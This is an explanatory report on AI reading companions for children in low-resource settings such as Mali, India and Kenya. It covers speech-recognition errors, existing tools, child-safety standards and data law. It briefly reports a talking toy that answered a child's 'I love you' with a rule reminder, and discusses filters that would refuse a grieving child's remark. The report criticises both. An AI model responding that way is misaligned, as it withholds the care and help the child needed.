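# Safe behaviour for AI reading companions used by young children in low-resource settings

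## What an AI reading companion does and where young children use one

An AI reading companion is software that helps a child learn to read by listening and responding to what the child says. The simplest kind listens to a child read a story aloud and points out misread words. Newer kinds hold spoken conversations, some with children who cannot read yet. An early example for families with cheap phones was Bolo, an Android app that Google (2019) released in India. It had 50 stories in Hindi, 40 in English and a character called Diya who encouraged and corrected the reader. Google later renamed the app Read Along.

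The demand comes from places where most children do not learn to read on time. The World Bank's *Foundational Learning* gives a 2022 estimate that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a text suited to their age. The share was 57% before the pandemic, according to Trialogue Knowledge Hub's *Teaching children to read*. The 70% estimate is now four years old, but there seems to be no newer official figure. Vosloo's *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity* (2025) puts the share at 89% in sub-Saharan Africa. In Pakistan it is about 80% on the World Bank's measure, according to the research organisation EdTech Hub, and 77% in a federal report covered by The Express Tribune's *Learning poverty deepens as 77% of 10-year-olds fail basic reading tests* (2026). IANS's *Literacy on paper, learning in crisis* (2026) reports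 a lower share for Bangladesh, where nearly half of children fail to read and follow a simple story, but that count covers ages seven to fourteen and so includes children who have had years longer to learn.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a seven-year-old girl in Bamako, the capital of Mali, gets her mother's phone for 15 minutes in the evening. This is realistic, since the Hindi app in *Teaching Hindi Literacy with an AI tutor* gives 15-minute lessons on a parent's phone in the afternoon or evening. The girl picks a short story in Bambara, which she speaks at home. She uses an app like An be kalan, a reading app from the Malian laboratory RobotsMali, which Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*. She is younger than that app's known users. Its makers recorded readers aged 9 to 18, and every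 child in their classroom trials was ten or older.

The screen shows the child one phrase, and she can play a recording of it before she tries reading it aloud. The microphone then turns sound into numbers, 16,000 a second for the recogniser documented in RobotsMali's *Soloni Be Kalan (TDT-CTC 114M)*. It picks up all the sound in the room, including her brother's voice and the radio. The app also has to decide when she has finished, which is difficult because a beginner may pause for three seconds in the middle of a word. Dembele and colleagues wrote special rules for splitting children's speech into pieces.

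Next, speech recognition software turns the speech into text. For each short slice of sound, a neural network gives a probability to every symbol it can write, and a decoder strings the likely symbols together into words. Dembele and colleagues tried a small network that writes single characters and one about six times larger that writes fragments of words. On a moderately priced phone, a Tecno Camon 40, the small one processed eight seconds of speech in under 0.3 seconds and the large one in 0.8 to 0.9, with no internet connection. The app now uses the larger one, though her mother's phone may well be slower than the Camon 40.

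The app then lines the transcript up with the printed phrase, word by word. This can go wrong, as in an English example where the page has "The old woman tied her goat to the tree" but the girl reads "the goat". The recogniser still writes "her goat", because it favours sequences of words that were common in its training data. It also writes "three" for "tree". Engineers score a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrongly substituted, omitted and inserted words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Here that is two out of nine, or 22%, which is also the overall rate of An be kalan's current model.

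But the app compares only the transcript with the page, so it makes two errors. It accepts "her" as correct although the child misread it (a missed misreading), and it tells her that "tree" was wrong although she read it correctly (a false correction). Her score of eight words out of nine is still right, but the app has corrected the wrong word.

Saeed Afshar, whose laboratory at Western Sydney University trained the models for a reading assessment in Pakistan, told EdTech Hub that every speech recogniser on the market is built on the assumption that the speaker is saying everything correctly. His team instead trained a model to detect only whether a child read a given word correctly. Training such a model requires recordings of children misreading words, labelled by human markers, and the team had trouble finding enough mistakes.

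Developers write the rules that determine how a reading app responds to a child. The app can colour a word, play the correct pronunciation, ask for the phrase again, or let a doubtful word go and move on. Someone also sets the confidence threshold the software must reach before it corrects the child. An be kalan gives feedback on each word and lets readers replay their own recordings before confirming them. Some tools also time each word. The MIT Solve entry *AI-Powered Oral Reading Fluency (ORF)* describes one that removes background noise and runs several speech recognisers on the same recording to produce transcripts with timestamps. Timing allows a tool to calculate how many words a child reads correctly per minute, a common measure of fluency.

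Finally, the app speaks its reply. If it has only a few dozen set replies, a person can record them all. Otherwise it needs speech synthesis, software that turns text into sound. Developers train a synthesiser on recordings of people reading known sentences, and it can then produce sentences that nobody recorded. *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages* (2021) explains that Bambara is a tonal language and that its writers can mark high and low tones with accents. When a text leaves the accents out, the synthesiser has to work out the tone from the surrounding words.

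### Three designs

So far, a person has written or approved every word that reaches the girl, but a companion can also use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates replies to what it is given. The model calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Further training makes its replies read more like helpful answers. The developer gives the model written instructions, such as to help a four-year-old count to ten, along with a transcript of the child's words. A synthesiser then speaks the reply to the child without anyone having read it first.

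Companions differ mostly in how much they let a child talk about things outside the story. For example, a girl might stop halfway through a story and tell the phone, "Our goat died."

A fixed-text tool only compares speech with a known text and gives prewritten feedback, so it cannot respond to her remark. When the words it recognises do not match the page, the app asks her to read the line again. An adult could have checked every possible reply in advance, though this one may seem cold. Read Along works roughly like this. Google designed the Android app for low-cost phones that several family members share. It runs offline and processes most voice data on the phone. Another example is Amira, an American read-aloud tutor that the charity Khushii used with 135 pupils in four Delhi municipal schools, according to IndiaAI Mission's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of Artificial Intelligence in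 Education*.

In a bounded conversation, the software generates dialogue but keeps to a set topic, sequence and number of turns. The girl might get a kind sentence about her goat, then a question about the goat in the story, then the next line to read. Ordinary code can count turns and stop at six. The topic limit is harder to enforce and less reliable, because it depends on the model following its instructions or on a second program catching off-topic replies.

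Appu, a voice tutor made by the non-profit Rocket Learning for Indian children aged three to six, comes closest to this design. In Google's *Transforming early childhood education with Appu, the GenAI-powered learning companion*, Rocket Learning's Vishal Sunil gives the example of a four-year-old who counts to three and hesitates. Appu then offers a hint about the legs of a chair or moves the numbers into a jungle story. Sunil describes structured sessions but does not explain what Appu does when a child changes the subject.

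Open conversation lets the child raise any subject. The girl can ask why the goat died, where it is now, and whether her grandmother will die too, and the model will generate an answer to each question. Open Magazine's *Intelligence Caution* describes a Cambridge study of three- to five-year-olds with a talking toy called Gabbo. When one child told the toy "I love you", it replied with a reminder to keep to the guidelines. The toy's makers could hardly have written a reply to everything a five-year-old might say, and this reply came from whatever general rule they used instead.

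### Low-resource settings and low-resource languages

"Low-resource" covers two separate problems. A low-resource setting is short of teachers, devices, connectivity, money or child-protection services. A low-resource language has little text or recorded speech available for training AI, even if many people speak it.

Bambara has many speakers but little data. It is the most widely spoken language in Mali, and *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages* estimates that about 14 million Malians use it as a common language. Dembele and colleagues started from models trained on only about 130 hours of open Bambara recordings. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), the top-ranked general recogniser got nearly half of all words wrong. UNICEF's *AI in Play* (2026) puts Twi and Mooré in the same position and contrasts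 them with English, Mandarin, Spanish and Hindi, which have vast digital archives.

Hindi is therefore not a low-resource language in this sense, but a village school in Bihar that teaches in Hindi is a low-resource setting. A Malian family in Paris with a new phone and fast broadband has only the language problem. The girl in Bamako has both problems, and they need different remedies. More recordings of children would improve the recogniser, but her household would still have only one phone.

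Internet use in Mali is limited, uneven and expensive, so RobotsMali chose neural networks small enough to run on a phone. Fixed-text tools work well under this constraint, but generated conversation usually needs a much larger model on a distant server, which makes the child wait for replies. Sunil told Google that when Appu was slow to answer, children lost interest or started talking over it.

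### Six tools and their status in late 2026

Much of the software in this field does little more than assess children's reading and send the result to an adult, whereas a companion responds to the child. The error over "tree" matters more in a companion. A ministry can use an assessment tool that sometimes marks the wrong word as misread, as long as its totals are right, but a companion that corrects a child on the wrong word teaches the child something false.

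| Tool | Place and language | Children | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral Reading Fluency tool | Gujarat, India | School pupils | Assesses only |
| Pakistan reading assessment | Islamabad area; English and Urdu | Mostly first and second grade | Assesses only; proof of concept |
| Nyansapo | Kenya; English, with local languages mixed in | Primary pupils | Assesses and groups pupils for teachers |
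| PadhAI | Bihar, India; Hindi | Classes 3 to 5 | Assesses; home practice in a pilot |
| An be kalan | Mali; Bambara | Ten and over in trials | Companion, fixed text |
| Appu | India; Hindi first | 3 to 6 | Companion, closest to bounded conversation |

The largest usage count is for the Oral Reading Fluency tool, which assesses reading but does not teach it. The software transcribes a pupil's reading and gives the school a digital record for each learner. By March 2025, the Gujarat state government and the non-profit Wadhwani AI had used it for more than 3.6 million assessments in 33,000 schools, and EdTech Hub's *How Might Low- and Middle-Income Countries Create Practical Ways to Use AI* (2026) still gives that figure. One pupil may account for several assessments.

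Cost explains much of the official interest. Sam Wilson, who ran the data collection in Pakistan, told EdTech Hub that a paper-based national reading assessment costs over a million pounds for around twenty thousand children. The Pakistani tool has a child read single letters and words into an offline tablet. It descends from an Australian app that its developers rebuilt for South African classrooms. The team recorded 1,700 children in 26 schools and collected 600,000 human markings, out of the roughly 1.4 million the full assessment would have needed. Many first-graders were too small to manage the headset and the tablet. No school relies on the tool yet.

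Nyansapo is more closely tied to the classroom. Halima Gongo, a journalist who visited a school in Kwale County on the Kenyan coast, describes an app that picks out the words a child missed and sorts pupils into small groups by ability. Mentors hold the phones, in class and at learning camps, and teachers listen to recordings and correct the app's assessments. Pupils there mix Kiswahili, Digo, Duruma and Kamba, and the developers say the app can recognise when a child understands an idea but lacks the English word. Gongo reports a total of more than 30,000 learners in 100 schools, but her article is undated, so it doesn't show how many still use the app in late 2026. In Lunga Lunga, where the project began, the project had cut back from five schools to three because there were too few mentors.

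PadhAI is changing from a tool that assesses children's reading into one they also practise with. The education charity Pratham built it to measure reading offline, and Pratham's *Digital Initiatives* describes its feedback as meant for educators and caregivers. The IndiaAI Mission counts more than 5,000 learners across India. According to Punjabi Jagran's *ਸਰਕਾਰੀ ਸਕੂਲਾਂ 'ਚ AI ਦਾ ਵੱਡਾ ਕਦਮ* (2026), selected government schools in two blocks of Samastipur district, Bihar, will use the app in a pilot until March 2027, and children will also practise with it at home after school, without the internet. Children practising at home may be using the app alone.

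The app An be kalan is already a small reading companion. Africanews' *Mali uses AI to teach school children in Bambara* (2025) reports that Mali's education ministry has turned to RobotsMali for reading material, and that the company has produced more than a hundred stories in Bambara. The published tests of the app consist of ten classroom trials in Bamako. Observers judged it suitable for continued use in nine trials, but noted minor problems in eight of those nine. The reading part uses fixed text, but the store description reproduced in MWM's *AN BE KALAN* also lists a translator between Bambara, French and English. The translator presumably accepts whatever a child enters, so the app as a whole may not be limited to fixed text.

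Appu's reach is the hardest to establish. Rocket Learning launched it in March 2025 in Hindi, with 20 more languages planned, according to The Week's *Rocket Learning launches AI-powered tutor Appu for children*. By 2026, Open Magazine described it as a tutor that spoke regional languages and reached children through the workers who run India's public childcare centres. The often-repeated figure of 50 million families is a target for 2030. Rocket Learning reaches about 4 million children, but the IndiaAI Mission gives that number for a different product, which marks photographed worksheets over WhatsApp. Google mentions an Appu pilot with "thousands" of children, and Lidji mentions a future randomised trial.

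Appu is also the only one of the six whose makers describe it as generating its own conversation, and it serves the youngest children. The seven-year-old in Bamako would be a year too old for Appu, a year or so too young for the Bihar pilot, and three years younger than anyone who has used An be kalan in a classroom trial.

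## What child-safety standards ask of a companion

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets out England's product safety standards for AI in schools, points developers to a British rule from 2005 that products must be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. For a reading companion, foreseeable use includes situations the makers did not plan for. A seven-year-old will pick up an app meant for ten-year-olds, a brother will shout the answers from across the room, and the phone's owner may be out at work. So a companion is safe for a child if its design and the adults and services around it make harm unlikely in the ways children actually use it, and bring help when harm does happen.

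Content filtering is much narrower. A safety filter is a word list or classifier that checks messages and blocks, redirects or flags some of them. It would let through "That word was wrong, try again", even when the child had read "tree" correctly, and each of the sixty cheerful messages that keep her awake until eleven. A filter that blocks talk of death would also stop her message "Our goat died" and give her a refusal when she wanted a kind word.

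Only one of the thirteen sections in the English standards covers filtering. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* accepts that content filters, age checks and parental controls are necessary, but treats safety as a minimum and the child's development and dignity as the aim. A reading app that says nothing harmful but teaches nothing still uses up the girl's 15 minutes on her mother's phone.

### Four classes of risk

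In 2021 the researchers Sonia Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova sorted the risks children face online into four categories: content, contact, conduct and contract. These categories differ in the role the child plays.

- **Content:** the child receives something harmful. A companion makes up a story about a goat and describes its slaughter in frightening detail.
- **Contact:** someone approaches the child or draws the child into a harmful exchange. A companion presents itself as a secret friend and asks a five-year-old who is at home.
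- **Conduct:** the child takes part in harmful behaviour among children, or suffers from it. A cousin replays a girl's recorded mistakes and sends them round the class.
- **Contract:** a commercial arrangement exploits the child. A company sells recordings of a boy's voice under terms that nobody in his family has read.

Contact risk used to involve another person, so the contact example would once have looked out of place. England's statutory safeguarding guidance for schools, which calls the fourth class "commerce", now defines contact risk more broadly. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), the version in force since 1 September includes harmful interactions with AI applications that simulate a human, such as chatbots and companions.

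The false correction over "tree" does not fit well into any of the four classes. Nobody would call the message harmful content, and no one has approached or exploited the girl. The English standards come closer, since under them a product should perform consistently as intended, and "unjustified confidence" is listed as a form of manipulation. A companion that firmly corrects a word it has probably misheard fails both standards. The four classes are a useful checklist for online dangers, but a maker who uses only this checklist will miss the most common way a reading companion can go wrong.

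### The main documents and their force

UNICEF has the longest-running guidance. It released a draft in September 2020 and a second version in 2021, then asked governments and companies to try it out. The third version, *Guidance on AI and children* (December 2025), draws on an expert consultation and a twelve-country study with children and caregivers. It sets ten requirements and now covers AI companions. *When AI becomes a friend* followed in June 2026, with a policy brief on chatbots and companions and separate recommendations for business.

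The charity 5Rights Foundation launched its *Children & AI Design Code* in March 2025. The code gives criteria that an AI system affecting children must meet, describes the risks, and provides a checklist for each stage of the system's life.

England's standards began as "expectations" in January 2025. *Generative AI in Education* (Department for Education, 2026) traces the work back to literature reviews, expert interviews and meetings with technology companies in 2024. More than 1,000 pupils then joined discussions in schools. The department published the updated standards in January 2026, adding sections on thinking skills, emotional development, mental health and manipulation.

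| Document | Date | Written for | Legal force | Core duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF guidance, version 3.0 | December 2025 | Governments and companies | None | Ten requirements, including safety, privacy, fairness and inclusion |
| UNICEF brief and business recommendations | June 2026 | Lawmakers and regulators; companies | None | Prevent harm from chatbots instead of reacting to it |
| English standards | January 2026 | Developers and suppliers to schools and colleges | Guidance, backed by some existing laws | Filter, log, alert, protect data, test, limit reliance and attachment |
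| 5Rights Foundation code | March 2025 | Companies and regulators | None | Assess and reduce risks to children at every stage |

UNICEF warns companies not to treat its business recommendations as a checklist for complying with national law. It also says how relevant they are depends on whether a company develops or deploys an AI system. A charity that builds a reading tutor on another firm's language model does some of both. It can write the tutor's instructions and choose its stories, but it cannot retrain the model.

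In *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation asks businesses to adopt its code and regulators to put the code's provisions into enforceable standards, which implies that the code is not yet binding.

The English case is less clear-cut. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* says only that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply. Schools, however, must follow the statutory safeguarding guidance, which refers them to the AI standards when they set up filtering and monitoring. The standards themselves therefore do not legally bind suppliers, but a careful school may refuse to buy from one that ignores them. Some duties in the standards also repeat existing law, particularly on data protection.

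The UK government earlier rejected amendments that would have set standards for classroom technology, a decision 5Rights Foundation criticised in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. On 10 November 2026, the government opened a consultation on a proposed certification scheme that it would run itself. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies join.

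The standards cover only generative AI products, so they probably don't apply to the reading part of an app like An be kalan, which uses fixed text. The app's false corrections can still mislead a child. UNICEF's guidance does apply to such an app because it covers AI systems in general, but it has no legal force.

### What binds a maker in Africa and South Asia

None of these documents binds a company in Nairobi or Patna that does not sell to English schools. The newer laws on chatbots do not help much either. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* covers Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states, and notes that most companion chatbots set a minimum age of 13 in their terms. A reading companion for four-year-olds is a different kind of product, made for children those terms exclude.

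According to UNICEF, no country has a comprehensive AI law specific to children. In the five countries compared here, the rules that apply most directly to a companion's maker come from data protection law.

| Place | Law | Drafts, policies and strategies |
|---|---|---|
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, with its main duties phased in | AI governance guidelines (2025) |
| Pakistan | Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 | Personal data protection bill (2023); national AI policy (2025) |
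| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | National AI strategy (2025) |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | Draft national AI strategy (2024) |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | AI policy framework (2024) |
| African Union | Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection, for states that have ratified it | Continental AI strategy (2024) |

Laws in force in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa generally require a parent's or guardian's consent before a company handles a child's data. Kenya's law also requires the company to protect the child's best interests when handling the data. Nigeria's law makes an exception to the consent requirement for some educational uses under a professional who owes a duty of confidentiality. That exception might cover a teacher's use of a companion, but it would be harder to apply to an app that a child opens alone at home.

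India's act goes further by treating everyone under 18 as a child and banning tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising aimed at children, as well as any use of their data likely to harm their well-being. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare, so the main duties are due to begin in May 2027. As of December 2026 these duties are not yet binding, but makers should already be designing for them.

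Pakistan has the weakest legal standards. Its parliament had not passed the data protection bill by the end of 2025, and the 2016 act covers crimes such as online stalking and child sexual abuse material but gives developers no guidance on how a reading app should treat a six-year-old.

The African Union's Malabo Convention, in force since June 2023, requires the states that have ratified it to pass their own laws, and it binds companies only through those laws. The African Union's AI strategy does not bind companies, and neither does international child-rights law, which applies to governments. The ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a joint statement urging states and businesses to protect children's rights in AI, but the statement is not binding.

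The binding rules mostly cover the recording of the girl's voice and hardly cover the replies she hears. A maker could get her mother's consent, store the recording securely, and still ship a companion that frightens her or teaches her to misread. General consumer and criminal law may apply to the worst cases, usually after the harm has happened. Before then, only a funder's conditions, a ministry's contract or a voluntary standard the maker chooses to adopt can govern how the companion behaves.

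### Should the English standards apply unchanged elsewhere?

A ministry or funder choosing such a standard might well pick England's, which gives developers much more exact instructions than a list of general requirements does. A simple argument for adopting it whole is that children everywhere have the same needs and an equal claim to protection, and the means to protect them are available. On this argument, a supplier should do for a school in Kwale whatever it must do for one in Kent.

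Children's needs are largely the same everywhere if we state them broadly. All children need adults and machines not to deceive, frighten or exploit them, and need help when in danger. There is some evidence that children also use AI in similar ways. UNICEF (2026) estimates from data in ten countries that at least 20 million children have used AI, and that more than 2 million, or one in ten, ask it for advice about things that worry them. The estimate combines children of different ages, so it doesn't show how often a five-year-old would confide in a reading app, but it suggests that a maker should expect some children to try.

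The needs differ in the details. A pupil in Kwale who mixes Kiswahili and Digo needs a companion that can follow both. Families differ over who should explain death to a child, or which adult a child can safely tell about a beating. This English standard requires a product to be "sensitive to the context", but a developer in London will not know the context in Kwale without asking people there.

Equal protection has much firmer support. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which all five countries have ratified, forbids discrimination in the rights it grants. In July 2026 a coalition including African and Asian child-rights groups applied this principle to AI in 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. The coalition asks governments to stop weaker protection in some countries from being used to exploit children, and wants companies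 to show that a system is safe before they sell it.

The best reason for insisting that child-safety standards apply unchanged in low-resource settings is that a company allowed to adapt them has a motive to conclude that local conditions require whatever is cheapest. A company that starts by noting that a village has no safeguarding lead can soon end up with a product that has no plan for a child in danger.

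Children with an equal claim to protection may still need different rules. The English standards require a product to hold the contact details of a school's safeguarding lead, the named person who receives and acts on child-protection concerns. If the girl in Bamako uses the app at home and no such person exists, copying this rule would satisfy the text of the standard without giving her the protection it gives a child in Kent.

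The third premise, that the means are available, is false in many low-resource settings. Under the English standards, the software should lock when a child reaches the time limit and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it, which assumes that one of them has access. Filters should also work across several languages. In spoken conversation, a filter usually checks the transcript, but speech recognisers still transcribe Bambara so poorly that even an excellent filter would often check sentences the child never said.

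Even in England, Davies (2026) suspects in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, many tools already in schools fall short of the new sections of the product safety standards. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that governance should rely less on documents and more on independent tests of how systems behave. In the autumn, the Department for Education was still working out what its standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Illustrating the Generative AI Product Safety Standards* invited people anywhere in the world to submit imagined products that comply, fail or are hard to judge. The standards rest on expert opinion and pupils' views, and there seems to be no trial showing that products which follow them harm fewer children, which is a reason to treat them as a careful first attempt in both England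 and Kenya.

Following one part of the English standards could break Indian law. Under these standards, products should report how long each learner uses them and how emotionally engaged the learner is. India's act bans behavioural monitoring of children. Its rules allow schools to monitor pupils for teaching and safety, but a company whose app a child uses at home may not qualify for that exception once the duties take effect.

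The argument fails as it stands, but much of the English text still applies. Many of its rules concern only what the maker builds. A companion should not flatter a child, use guilt to keep her reading, tell her to keep secrets or mix advertisements into a lesson. The maker should state the intended age, avoid exaggerated claims and test each new version before release. None of these rules requires a safeguarding lead or a good internet connection, and I see no case for relaxing them in Mali, where fewer adults may be near enough to notice a problem.

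The other rules depend on people or services outside the product, so the protection has to be separated from the mechanism that delivers it. The time limit is an easy case, because the protection owed to the child is an end to the session, and a timer that resets itself the next morning can provide that without a teacher. Complaints are similar, because a parent who cannot read can't use a web form and needs a number to call or a person to visit instead.

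Filtering in Bambara is harder because it has no cheap substitute. But a maker can remove the need for a filter by limiting the companion to stories and replies that a Bambara speaker has checked. This gives the child the protection from harmful replies that the English filter was meant to provide. It also answers the worry that companies will use local conditions as an excuse, since a company missing a safeguard would have to offer less conversation, not the same conversation with less protection.

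The drawback is that a child in Kent may be able to talk with her companion about the goat, while the girl in Bamako can only read about one. That is unequal too, and a funder who accepts it should also pay for the Bambara recordings and testing that could end the inequality.

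## Errors in hearing and speaking a local language

A reading companion can mishear a child, for example by writing "three" after she reads "tree". It can also make mistakes in what it writes or says to her, such as misspelling a Bambara word or pronouncing it in the wrong tone. Recordings of children help with mishearing, but a fluent adult needs to check the stories and replies for the companion's own mistakes. In a generated conversation, mishearing also leads to wrong replies. If the recogniser turns "Our goat died" into a sentence about a coat, the language model will reply about the coat.

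### Why a low word error rate can mislead

As a formula, the word error rate (WER) is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, omitted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the child spoke. If a boy says "the goat ran to the river" and the transcript reads "the coat ran to river bank", there is one error of each kind in six words, so the rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words the software may insert.

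A low word error rate is desirable in dictation, but it may mean very little in a reading tutor. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Smith, Yee and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports tests on recordings of 367 children aged five to nine reading English sentences. As a baseline, the team ignored the recordings and used the printed sentence as the transcript. This gave a word error rate of 6.5%, since the children had read most words correctly. A medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, had an error rate of 9.7% without extra training. The baseline had the lower error rate even though it can never detect a misreading.

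Two rates matter more to the child than the word error rate: the share of correctly read words that the software wrongly corrects, and the share of misread words that it misses. In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), Whisper had a respectable word error rate of 9.4% on recordings of 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13, but it caught only 31% of the reading mistakes, and nearly half of the mistakes it reported were not real.

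The team's best system first gave Whisper a prompt containing invented reading mistakes, which made it more likely to keep stumbles in its transcript. A large language model then compared the transcripts from Whisper and a second recogniser with the printed story. The word error rate fell to 5.1%. More usefully, the system caught 70% of the reading mistakes, and 76% of the mistakes it reported were real.

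### How recognisers erase mistakes

These errors start with the training data. Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASR In Literacy* that developers train large recognisers on audio paired with tidy transcripts, which mostly leave out repeated words and false starts. The recogniser learns to leave them out too. It also uses the rest of the sentence to interpret unclear sounds, which is how the girl's "the goat" became "her goat" in the transcript.

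A speech recogniser can leave out a child's reading mistakes even when its overall error rate is relatively low. In *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023) tested two recognisers on recordings of pupils in Ghana reading English aloud. Whisper had a word error rate of 13.5%, against 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0. But when one pupil misread a word and then corrected it, Whisper wrote only "he looked", while wav2vec 2.0 kept the mistake and wrote "he locked he looked". However, wav2vec 2.0 also wrote "Russian" when a pupil said "rushing", so a tutor built on it would correct children for a Ghanaian accent.

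Showing one word at a time removes context that can mislead a speech recogniser but can also help it. *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (Chevtchenko, Navas and colleagues, 2025) tested a recogniser covering 1,162 languages on recordings of South African pupils in grades 1 to 4. Each recording was a correct reading of a single isiXhosa letter or word, but the recogniser transcribed only 6.9% of them correctly. It got "ewe", the word for yes, right 41% of the time, and the consonant "hl" right in one of 423 recordings.

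### Children, accents, mixed languages and noise

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so the same word produces a different sound wave when a child says it. Children also pause more and make words up. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a screening system for young readers, notes that developers train speech recognisers mainly on adult speech and that these recognisers work poorly on children's speech.

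*Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment* (Smit, Louw and Kamper, 2025) describes an experiment in Afrikaans with a method meant for teachers working in a language that has no speech recogniser. One adult recorded 15 examples of each of 16 words, and the software compared new recordings with those examples. It judged about 95% of words correctly when the new speaker was an adult, but about 65% when the speakers were four- and five-year-olds, where guessing would give 50%. It could not reliably tell "huis" (house) from "muis" (mouse) when children said them. The children's recordings were also noisier, so age may not explain the whole difference.

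Accent is a separate difficulty because the software has to accept regional pronunciations and still catch misreadings. Scientific Learning, a maker of reading software, recorded 685 speakers from the southern United States because its program was stopping Southern readers on words they had read correctly. In Pakistan, even local language experts found it hard to judge some readings. EdTech Hub reports that they debated for hours over an Urdu letter that can stand for a "w" or an "oo", so two different readings may both be right. The software also had the most trouble with words on which human markers disagreed. A companion should not correct children on such words, since fluent adults cannot agree on the correct reading.

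Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation, causes another kind of mistake. A recogniser built for one language usually transcribes a word from another as the closest-sounding word in its vocabulary. A child in Kwale who sees "dog" and says "mbwa", the Kiswahili word, has understood the page without reading the English. She needs to hear that she has the right animal, and then the English word. The Bambara, isiXhosa and Ghanaian tests all used fixed texts or words in one language, so their error rates don't show how often software would mishandle an answer like hers.

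Noise makes these errors worse. The isiXhosa recordings last about four seconds each and often contain classroom sounds or several attempts at the same word. In Ghana, the researchers chose 60 recordings partly for their sound quality, so an ordinary classroom would probably produce more errors than they reported.

Some teams have also left the weakest readers out of the training data. *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages* (2025) describes recordings of 654 pupils in the first two years of primary school in Singapore, reading and answering questions in Tamil and Malay. The researchers adapted their speech recogniser using only sentences of medium or high fluency, to avoid nonsense input. That probably made training easier, but it meant the recogniser was not adapted to the speech of the children who would need a companion most.

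*Dhvani* (Rustagi, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) used artificially generated examples of mispronounced Hindi because real recordings were so scarce. The trial of its feedback involved 22 people aged 15 to 49, who rated their own pronunciation before and after, so it gives no evidence about six-year-olds learning to read.

### Results in Bambara and other languages

For the Bambara study behind An be kalan, Dembele and colleagues collected 55 hours of reading from 60 children and teenagers in the Bamako region, most of them between 13 and 17. They kept 47 hours after cleaning, but these contained only 1.6 hours of unique text because many readers read the same books. They held back 11 readers and 11 books for the test, about 53 minutes in all.

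Training on these recordings cut the word error rate from 0.42 to 0.22. For children under ten it fell from 0.56 to 0.29, so even the improved recogniser got more than a quarter of their words wrong. The youngest reader in the project was nine, so "under ten" appears to cover only nine-year-olds. They supplied 93 phrases in the test, compared with 527 from readers aged 10 to 15. The classroom trials included no one under ten. There is no error rate for the seven-year-old girl in Bamako, but the trend with age suggests that hers would be higher than 0.29.

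More hours of the same books barely helped. The larger recogniser reached an error rate of 23% with the 1.6 hours of different text, and adding more than 45 hours of repeat readings lowered it only to 22%. Its error rate on its own training recordings fell below 4%, while on new material it stayed near 23%. Offering only stories from the training recordings could well reduce false corrections, but a recogniser that has almost memorised a story may write the expected word whatever the child reads. The published results do not show whether this happens, because they give error rates for words and characters but do not count the misreadings that the app caught or missed.

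The isiXhosa team had more success when it trained models to judge each reading right or wrong instead of transcribing it. Chevtchenko and colleagues took the same approach as the Pakistani team. Three fluent speakers marked each of 14,971 recordings, and the team used the 85% on which all three agreed. The best model judged 92% of test recordings correctly. However, an experienced assessor checked a sample of the unanimous marks and disagreed with 15% of them, so the labels used to train the model were uncertain.

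Software can tolerate far more speech-recognition errors when it only has to judge a child's overall level. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025), Louw, Sharratt and colleagues asked four- and five-year-olds to tell a story from pictures. Their speech recognisers got 34% of characters wrong in isiXhosa and 28% in Afrikaans. A language model using those transcripts still decided correctly whether a child needed extra help in 64% of isiXhosa cases and 89% of Afrikaans ones, the same as with accurate human transcripts. A speech therapist who re-marked some of the stories scored 70% and 80%. The samples were small, with 28 children per language in the main test and ten per language in the therapist's.

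The Ghanaian results fit this pattern. Whisper's automatic scores for correct words per minute correlated at 0.96 with human experts' scores and differed from them by an average of five words a minute. The readers were 13 to 18 years old and read in English, so the result does not apply to small children reading Kiswahili. Reliable scores also do not guarantee reliable corrections, as the girl's eight words out of nine showed.

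Two Tanzanian projects are working with younger children. One, *Digitization of early grade reading assessments in Tanzania using voice AI*, collected Kiswahili recordings of letter sounds, syllables and made-up words, which a speech recogniser must identify without the context of a familiar sentence. The other, *Findings from developing an AI-supported early literacy assessment for student self-assessment*, trained an offline test on recordings from more than 500 pupils, and its trials included children in grades 1 to 4. Its summary calls the error rates "satisfactory", but neither project's summary gives figures.

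The Pakistani team had three people mark each of 200,000 recordings and aimed for a model that agreed with them at least 90% of the time. EdTech Hub reports that the model's total scores were close to the markers' for both weak and fluent readers. It does not report how often the model marked a correctly read word as wrong, which the maker of a reading companion would need to know.

### When to correct a child

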